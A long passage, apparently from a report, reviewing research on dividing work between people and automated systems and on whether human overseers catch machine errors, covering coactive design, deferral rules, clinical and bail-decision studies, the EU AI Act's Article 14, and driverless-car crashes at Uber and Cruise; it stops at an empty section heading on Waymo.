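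*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) compares the benefits people expect from automation with what researchers have observed. For example, buyers expect operators to need less knowledge, but operators need new knowledge about the machine. When it hands a problem back to them, they may have too little context to decide well. The article also criticizes the use of levels of autonomy, citing a 2012 US Defense Science Board task force that advised the Pentagon to stop debating how to define them. A mission consists of many functions running at once, and the best division of work can differ between functions and change within minutes.

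The word "myth" overstates this evidence. Field studies show that automation changes the remaining work, often in ways designers didn't expect, but not that the new arrangement is usually worse. Bradshaw and colleagues also accept that removing people makes sense for some factory jobs. A designer can accept the whole objection and still automate, after working out what the new jobs will be.

Some critics rewrote the list instead of discarding it. Clark, in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*, summarises a 2002 paper in which Robert Hoffman, Woods and two colleagues proposed an "Un-Fitts list" of what machines need from people. On this list, people make up for machines' literalness by keeping them aligned with the context, keeping them stable when the world changes, and repairing the categories they use to describe it.

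*The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a column in Communications of the ACM, recommends giving people the tasks that depend on context and machines the tasks that engineers can automate. But its main example shows how this division can fail when the person has too little time. In the column's account of an American drone strike in Afghanistan in August 2021, software had marked a car as a likely suicide bomber, and a human operator had the final decision. The operator reportedly had a doubt but no time to pursue it, and the strike killed a family.

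### Coactive design

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) propose a method in which designers work out how people and machines will depend on each other at each step, then build whatever those dependencies require. A dependency is "hard" if one side cannot do the step without the other, and "soft" if help would only make the step faster or more reliable.

In an early example from Terrence Fong's research, a remotely driven robot could steer round obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. When it was unsure, it sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a person's handheld computer. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

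For the arrangement to work, the person must be able to see the obstacle (observability), the robot must reliably ask before it drives on (predictability), and the person's answer must change what the robot does (directability). If any of these is missing, the person's knowledge cannot affect how the robot drives.

The designer finds such requirements for a larger task by filling in a table that rates, for each step, how well each team member could do it alone and how much each could help the other. Johnson's team used this method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Each team controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a link with a delay of at least half a second, and one task was to pick up a hose. The table below simplifies the analysis by Johnson's team.

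| Step | Robot | Distant operator | What they need from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance while walking | Can do it | Can't help, because of the delay | Nothing, so the walking software must be very reliable |
| Recognise the hose | Can't do it | Can do it easily | The operator sees the robot's video and marks the hose's position in the robot's 3D model |
| Position the hand | Can do it, but sometimes fails | Can do it, but sometimes fails | The operator sees a virtual arm, which turns red if the real arm can't reach, and can drag it to a new position before the robot moves |
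| Check the grip | Can't do it | Can do it | The operator sees the hand from any angle, knows the next action, and can pause or change it |

The table helped the team decide not to write software to recognise the hose, because it would never have been as reliable as the operator. They put the effort into walking, where nobody could help the robot.

It also explained why the team's automated grasps often failed. The team had recorded one successful grasp and replayed it as a script, but the robot could not check its own grip and the script gave the operator no chance to check it. The team then let the operator step through the script and see each action in advance, but any failure still meant abandoning the script and recording a new one. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip an action.

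In the competition, the team ran 50 scripts over five attempts at the hose task. Half ran without intervention. Eight did not do what they were meant to, but the team recovered each time. The operator used the virtual arm for 99% of arm commands and older joint-by-joint controls for the other 1%, but the team says it would have failed three of the five attempts without the older controls. Over all the tasks, the team scored 52 out of 60 and won, ahead of the runner-up's 39.

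One win by the method's inventors is weak evidence for the method, because the teams also differed in skill and software. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it. The result also depended on a lot of human attention, with an average of nine pauses and seven corrections per attempt at the hose task. A hospital that sorts hundreds of scans a day could not supervise each one that closely.

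The judgements in the table also reflect only the conditions that the designer can foresee. A designer may write "can do it" for a robot that balances very well on every surface except one that nobody tested. When people notice that such a judgement is wrong, the method makes it easier for them to step in.

### In defence of the list

De Winter and Dodou think the critics judge Fitts's list by the wrong standard. They see it as a scientific theory, which should explain and predict which functions engineers automate, and not as a design procedure. They argue that it meets all six criteria they use for a good theory, including plausibility, simplicity and how well it applies to new cases. The main pattern it describes is that engineers automate a function when machines do it better than people. In aircraft and power plants, computers collect data and make routine adjustments while operators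 diagnose problems and plan, much as the list would predict.

De Winter and Dodou complain that the alternatives are too vague to test. Dekker and Woods told developers in 2002 to stop asking "who does what" and to make machines into good team players. De Winter and Dodou reply that an engineer can't use this advice to decide whether to automate a particular function. Their complaint was fair in 2011, but it applies less to coactive design, which produces specific, checkable requirements.

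They also point out that the 1951 report anticipated many of the critics' concerns. The report expressed doubt that people could watch a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down. It predicted that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose some of their skill at flying by hand, and it called for giving operators active roles to keep them alert.

This shows that Fitts wasn't naive, but a theory can correctly predict how engineers divide work even if they divide it badly. The division of work on the 737 MAX closely matched the list, with MCAS handling the fast, repetitive control task and the pilots handling diagnosis. The crashes came from how MCAS and the pilots interacted, which the list doesn't cover.

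Fitts also came to have doubts, and in 1962 he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". He had noticed that anyone who understands exactly how a person performs a function can, in principle, build a machine to do it. The left-hand column would then contain only the functions psychologists hadn't yet explained. Even that boundary is now unreliable, because a network can learn from data to recognise faces although nobody can say how people do it.

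### Learning to defer

Lists, levels and tables divide work by type of task. But a machine may be better than a person at most cases of a task and much worse at a few. An alternative is to divide the work case by case, with the machine handing over only the cases where a person would do better. Sheridan and Parasuraman made an early proposal of this kind in 2000, which compared expected values, according to De Winter and Dodou. Machine-learning researchers now call their version "learning to defer".

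Let e_M be the chance that the machine gets this case wrong and e_H the chance that the person does. A mistake costs C, and asking the person costs c. If the machine acts alone, the expected cost is e_M × C. If it asks, the expected cost is e_H × C + c. Asking is therefore cheaper when

(e_M − e_H) × C > c

Suppose a program pays a company's invoices. A wrong payment costs 10,000 dollars, and having a clerk check one costs 20. On a routine invoice, the program is wrong 0.1% of the time, and the clerk, who has seen hundreds like it that week, is wrong 0.5% of the time:

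(0.001 − 0.005) × 10,000 = −40 dollars

Asking would add 40 dollars in expected mistakes, before counting the clerk's time, so the program should pay the invoice itself.

Now an invoice arrives from a regular supplier with new bank details. Here the program is wrong 20% of the time and the clerk 5%:

(0.20 − 0.05) × 10,000 = 1,500 dollars

The clerk's check costs 20 dollars and saves an expected 1,500 dollars in mistakes. At these prices, it's worth asking the clerk whenever the program's error rate is more than 0.2 percentage points above the clerk's.

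But the program can only estimate its error rate. If nothing in its model distinguishes changed bank details from a routine update, its estimate will still be 0.1%, so it will compute −40 dollars again and pay. At the true error rate, paying has an expected cost of 2,000 dollars, compared with 520 for asking.

Assigning a higher cost to mistakes does not help. The program's estimate of its own error is below the clerk's, so the left side of the rule is negative whether a mistake costs 10,000 dollars or 10 million. Applying the rule therefore involves all the difficulties of estimating error outside the model. The company could add a fixed rule that a clerk must check every change of bank details, but somebody has to think of that case first.

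Engineers collect past cases for which they know the right answer, the machine's answer and a person's answer. They train a second program, a router, to predict whether the machine or the person will be right. They can also train the machine and the router together, which makes the machine better at the cases it will keep but worse at those it will pass on. This can improve the combined result, but it makes the machine a poor substitute when no person is available.

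### Deferral with real decision-makers

Medical screening provides some of the best evidence, because hospitals have records of what doctors decided and what happened to the patients. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues described CoDoC, a system that learns when to use an AI's reading of a scan and when to use the clinicians' opinion. They tested it on records from British breast screening, where two people normally read each scan. CoDoC would have reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' work by 66%.

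The clinicians in those records read the scans without AI. The study therefore assumes that they would make the same decisions if they received only the cases a machine referred to them, the assumption that Woods calls a myth.

Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues tested the assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022). They asked people to judge wildlife photographs that an AI system had deferred to them, and varied what they told people about the system. People were more accurate when they knew that the system had deferred but did not see its answer. So e_H in the rule can change for the same person depending on how a question is presented, and a router trained on old records may have the wrong value for it.

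One large test in real practice is MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women. For half of them, software scored each breast scan for risk, and the scan then went to one radiologist, or to two if its score was among the highest. For the other half, two radiologists read every scan, as usual. In results published in 2025, screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44% fewer readings. False alarms were only slightly more common with the software.

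This arrangement is more cautious than the invoice program's. The software decided how many people would look at a scan, but at least one person looked at every scan, including any with a cancer that the software had scored as low risk. The radiologists also saw the risk scores and marks on suspicious areas. The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from dividing the work better and how much from this extra help.

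## Do human overseers supply the knowledge the machine lacks?

Human oversight means that a person watches a system and has the knowledge, authority and time to correct or stop it, as when a hospital keeps a radiologist on every scan. One argument for it is that the person may know something the machine doesn't. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should override the formula, because nobody could have listed every such accident in advance.

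Meehl meant the broken leg as an exception. He had collected about 20 studies that compared predictions by psychologists and other experts with those of simple formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in all but one. William Grove and colleagues later pooled 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), and the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly beat the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts clearly won in only 6% to 16%.

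Grove's figures compare experts with formulas and don't count overrides. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that experts who can override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions about cinema visits and gets 800 right. Ten of its 200 mistakes involve broken legs, and an observer who knows about the broken legs and reverses only those ten predictions raises the total to 810. If the observer also reverses 100 other predictions on worthless hunches, that corrects about 20 mistakes but introduces about 80 new ones, and the total falls to about 750. The observer knew more than the formula but still made the results worse, because reversing a prediction helps only when the formula is more likely to be wrong than right in that case.

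### Radiologists with more information than the AI

An overseer therefore needs useful extra knowledge and the ability to combine it with the machine's output. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested these two requirements separately in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays in four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI's predictions added, with the patient's history added, or with both added. The history included the treating doctor's reason for the scan, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had learned from about 250,000 X-rays but had no access to the history, which privacy rules make hard to collect for training. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined opinion of five experienced specialists as the standard.

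The radiologists were more accurate when they had the patient's history, so they did have useful knowledge that the AI lacked. The AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them and they moved their estimates towards its predictions. Their diagnoses improved when the AI's prediction was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain.

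In the statistical model that best fits their answers, the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. For example, suppose 10% of similar patients have a disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is nine times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. The odds become

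1/9 × 9 = 1, or a 50% chance.

The AI then reports strong evidence of the disease, but only because of the same shadow. The right answer is still 50%. A radiologist who treats the report as new evidence of the same strength multiplies by nine again:

1/9 × 9 × 9 = 9, or a 90% chance.

Agarwal and colleagues show that AI help can do harm when people count the same evidence twice, but not merely because they give the AI too little weight, since a person who moves too little towards good evidence still improves. The researchers calculate that a hospital should usually give each case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction, much as in the deferral rule for invoices. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own evidence, many more cases would suit a radiologist with AI help. However, the sorting would depend on the AI's prediction,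 so it could not pick out a patient whose history contradicts a confident AI prediction.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment, also found that people give AI recommendations too little weight.

Radiologists who work with an AI for longer seem to trust it more. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it reported, and by the second year 12%. Some radiologists still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all of them. Patient mortality did not change. The fall in rejections could mean that the radiologists had learned when the software was right, or that they had stopped checking, and agreement rates alone can't show which. Each radiologist's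 monthly scans also nearly doubled, which would make careful checking harder.

### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Courts provide a harder test, because judges often override algorithms and the consequences are recorded. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies an American city where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm estimates each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommends release or detention. The judge also has information the algorithm lacks, such as signs of mental illness.

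A judge who detains more people will see less misconduct even without any skill at predicting it. To allow for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, for instance, they asked how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had instead released the 70% with the lowest risk scores.

Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so the defendants one judge detained resemble some of those a more lenient judge released. The researchers used misconduct among the released defendants to estimate the missing outcomes, and several methods gave similar results.

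On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random choices. The 10% who beat the algorithm had similar political affiliations and years of experience to the rest, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The difference in accuracy between judges seems to come from how they use information that the algorithm lacks. More accurate and less accurate judges treated the recorded facts in much the same way and overrode the algorithm at similar rates. In a survey, the more accurate judges said they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the less accurate judges said they gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after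 hearing about a different defendant's arrest for a violent crime.

Some overseers supply what the machine lacks, but a rule that lets everyone override it will also let in a lot of noise. A court could let only the best judges override, but it would have to measure each judge's record over many cases, and a judge who beat the algorithm in the past might not do so after the algorithm changes.

### Call screeners and wrong scores

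The most encouraging evidence comes from an accident at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records about the family. The software flagged the highest-risk cases, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged case uninvestigated.

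A fault then caused the software to read some records as zeros and display wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares recalculated scores with the workers' decisions on 11,802 calls. The workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases but only 57% of those the software had flagged by mistake.

They did better when a score was too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

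De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers succeeded partly because they had the details of the call and could open the records that the software had misread. They had also done the job before the scores existed, so they knew how to read the records. New workers who had always had a score might do worse, but the study could not test this.

The errors in Allegheny were mostly faults in the inputs, like the lamp that heats the thermostat's sensor. The researchers judged the workers mainly against the score that the same algorithm should have displayed, so their results provide less evidence about facts the algorithm never used.

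In *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), Rohan Alur and colleagues developed a test for knowledge that human experts have and a machine lacks. They used it to check whether emergency doctors know anything useful beyond the standard risk score that already guides decisions to admit patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut.

A simplified version of the test uses pairs of patients with identical records. In each pair, the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one turned out to need hospital care. If the doctors know nothing beyond the records, they should have admitted the patient who needed care in about half the pairs. If they did so in 70 of 100 pairs, they very probably know something more, because chance would produce a result at least that good only about once in 25,000 tries.

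The real test gave strong evidence that the doctors' decisions contained information missing from the score. The doctors may still predict worse than the score, because an expert can know something useful about a few patients and make so many other mistakes that the algorithm wins overall. A hospital that gets this result has a reason to keep its doctors involved, but it still has to find a way to separate their knowledge from their errors.

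### Averages over many experiments

Two reviews by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone at MIT measure how often people and AI do better together than apart. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) did the same for generative AI, which includes chatbots, using an almost entirely different set of studies. Both reviews measure differences in standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between tasks. If people's scores on a test typically vary by 10 points around the average, a difference of 0.5 is 5 points.

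| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helps people on average, but a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. Stronger AI has not removed this loss. In the 2026 review, however, the last row is based on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data for that review, and the human authors checked only a sample of 30 papers at each step.

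The 2024 review found that the result depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task alone. The combination beat both when the person was better (an effect size of 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (an effect size of 0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people using the AI with 69%. When classifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

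These experiments weigh against human oversight of very capable systems, but they don't settle whether people should oversee them. A person reading a hotel review sees the same text as the AI, so participants had little local knowledge to add. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to rare disasters. An overseer who makes routine decisions slightly worse might still be worth having if they catch one catastrophic mistake, though we would need evidence that they do.

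### Why overseers miss what they could have caught

Even an overseer with better knowledge may not be able to use it when the machine fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. The operator must then check the work of a machine that was installed because it does the job better.

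Monitoring an autonomous system is hard because so little happens. Bainbridge cites evidence that people can't keep their attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. People also tend to miss rare targets. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner report that people searching pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. As a machine becomes more reliable, its errors become rarer, so overseers may be more likely to miss them.

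Taking over from an automatic system is hard because the operator has lost track of the situation. People who control a process by hand know its recent history and what it is likely to do next, but someone who has only been watching has to work this out during the emergency. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so the operator takes over only when the fault is too large for the controller to correct.

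Operators also lose skill when they don't practise, as Fitts's team had predicted for pilots. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. These lapses are more worrying than a loss of manual control, because an overseer's job is to think ahead and diagnose faults.

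A recent medical study points the same way. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI for other colonoscopies, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

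Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence against it. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't report it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured the second kind of error in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with an automated aid. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had the same gauges but no aid.

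Wrong advice can mislead experts too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 45%. This is consistent with the finding that radiologists give AI too little weight. An overseer who can't tell good advice from bad can trust a good system too little on average and still follow it too often when it is wrong.

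Many overseers also have too little time. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had used a computer system to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figure is right, the doctors' knowledge made no difference, because nobody can read a medical file that quickly.

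Responsibility also affects overrides. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For instance, if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the algorithm's advice can point to it, while one who went against it would take the blame alone.

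In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how overseers can take the blame for an accident even if they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the system had sent the command to close the valve, not that the valve had closed. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had relied on that light.

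Elish's argument is about who gets the blame. It gives companies and courts a reason to check whether an overseer had a real chance to intervene, but it doesn't show that operators never deserve blame.

### Which remedies work?

The most popular remedy is to show people more about the AI's answer, such as an explanation or a confidence figure. In the 2024 review, neither made a significant difference. The 2026 review found that AI helped people more when it explained its answers, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such comparisons between studies don't establish causes. Experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways, such as using better systems.

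Another approach is to slow people down. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tried this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. However, participants liked the most effective designs least, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thinking.

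Training helps somewhat. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey exposed some trainees to failures of an automated aid for diagnosing faults in a simulated plant. These trainees later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but the training did not prevent every mistake. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing problems the aid had failed to report. Pairs made as many errors as people working alone.

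Accountability has mixed results. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which it reduced automation bias. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to their usual behaviour shortly afterwards. Misconduct changed little, so public pressure changed the judges' decisions without making their use of the algorithm more effective.

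Dividing a task between a person and an AI may be more promising than asking the person to check a finished answer. In the 2026 review, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. But the evidence is limited, because only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could have been due to chance.

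### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software used in hiring, credit scoring or policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as the circumstances require, an overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly;
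- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

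These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts. The EU postponed both dates in July 2026, the first to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

Engineers can provide most of what the last two items on the list require, since a stop button or an override either works or doesn't. People are much less likely to manage the first item reliably, because they have to notice rare failures in a system that usually works. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since the training in Skitka and Mosier's study helped when the system gave wrong instructions but not when it failed to give a warning. The two-person rule could work better than the pairs in that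 study did, because the law requires separate checks and those pairs worked together. But two people who separately check the same blurred photograph may still make the same mistake.

The evidence suggests that people can meet Article 14's demands in favourable conditions. In Allegheny County, for example, workers had their own information, experience of doing the job without the machine, and time to check. Article 14 gives developers a reason to create such conditions but sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. A company could therefore appoint a well-trained overseer with full authority who catches almost none of the machine's errors.

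In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. He wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm. Agencies could gather some of that evidence by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many the overseers catch. Airports already test baggage screeners this way by inserting images of weapons into X-rays. This method measures attention well, but testers can only plant errors that someone has already thought of.

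## How are driverless cars designed around what they do not understand?

Companies that build driverless cars know the cars will meet situations their models don't cover, so they restrict where the cars may drive, give them a safe way to stop, and let them ask a remote human for advice. Alphabet's Waymo leads the American market and has the most experience with this approach. It gives over half a million rides a week, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

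### Limits, levels and safe stops

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions its designers built it for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. The term comes from J3016, a standard by the engineering society SAE International. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that in early November 2026, Waymo's domain covered city streets in 15 metropolitan areas but freeways in only five of them.

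A domain can exclude only conditions that somebody can name and check for. A company can keep its cars off a freeway by changing their maps, and it can park them when ice is forecast. But a rule against driving on flooded roads works only if the company or the car can tell that a road has flooded.

The same standard defines six levels of driving automation by what the system does and what it leaves to a person.

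| Level | The system | The person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and corrects the system when necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving within its domain | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its domain and can reach a safe stop alone | Has no driving duties within the domain |
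| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a person could drive | Has no driving duties |

Waymo's cars are at level 4. The levels describe how responsibility is divided between the car and its driver, so a higher level doesn't mean a more capable car. A shuttle that circles a car park at walking pace can be at level 4, while a car that can handle almost every road in the country is at level 2 if its driver has to keep watching. Levels 2 and 3 rely on a person to step in, and that person may not be paying attention after an hour with nothing to do. A level 4 car doesn't rely on a person in this way, but it has to detect when it can't continue.

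When that happens, the car must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that makes a crash less likely. It might stop where it is or pull over to the kerb. Stopping in the lane is quick but can block an ambulance or leave passengers in fast traffic. Pulling over gets the car out of the way, but the car needs an accurate model of its surroundings to get there safely. The best way to stop depends on the situation, which the car may already be misreading.

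### A question to a distant person

Often the car only needs advice. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or suggestions, but the car still controls the driving. This differs from remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes.

Waymo described in a 2024 post how its cars get help from remote staff, whom it calls fleet response. If a car can't tell which lane a row of cones closes, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who sees live video from the car's cameras and a 3D picture of what its software has detected. The assistant can rewind the video, for example to look at a sign the car has already passed. The assistant might then mark the left lane as closed, tell the car to use the right lane, or draw a path around the cones. The car checks this advice against its own sensor data before driving on, and can reject it if, for instance, a cyclist has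 moved into the path.

The car and the person divide the work much as Fong's operators did with the robot that asked them about obstacles. The person interprets the scene and the car handles the timing, so a delay in the connection does less harm than it would in remote driving. In its February 2026 submissions to the US Senate, Waymo reported that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half of its assistants worked in the Philippines. Waymo put the typical one-way delay in the connection at about a quarter of a second or less, which doesn't include the time a person takes to understand the scene and answer.

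A ratio of one assistant to 43 cars is possible only because the cars rarely request help. At that ratio, the assistants can't watch every car for mistakes, so a car that misidentifies the cones with high confidence will probably get no help.

### Uber in Tempe

Two earlier crashes show in detail what a car's model contained when the car hurt someone. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructed how the software had classified Herzberg.

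| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None yet |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

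Herzberg was walking steadily across the road the whole time. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians who crossed away from a marked crossing. A person who sees a shape moving from left to right expects it to keep moving, whether it's a pedestrian, a bicycle or a rolling shopping trolley, but Uber's software had to classify the object before it could predict where it would go.

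The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. It was travelling at about 44 mph, and hard braking stops a car from that speed in about three seconds. But even after the software detected the danger, Uber's programming delayed its response by another second to prevent sudden braking for false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph.

The Volvo that Uber had modified came with automatic emergency braking, a simple, separate safeguard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Uber had set this braking system to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, and the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

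The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber's safety management, including its failure to guard against operators becoming complacent. Uber had relied on the operator to make up for gaps in its model by watching for rare failures.

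### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian crossing the road. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, but it struck her, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

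Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. Exponent's technical report found that the software had classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car and had lost track of the woman. One camera still showed her feet and lower legs, which the software detected briefly but did not identify as part of a person. In the software's model, the car had been in a minor collision and was blocking a lane with nobody underneath it, so the car pulled over.

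The woman was still under the car. A driver who saw a pedestrian fall in front of the bonnet and felt a bump would know she was still there. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Pulling over was meant to be the safe response, so the minimal risk condition failed as well as perception. Cruise then recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they stay put after this kind of collision. That fixes the rule for one case, but a car that always stays put will sometimes stop in a dangerous place.

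### Waymo, December 2025 to November 2026

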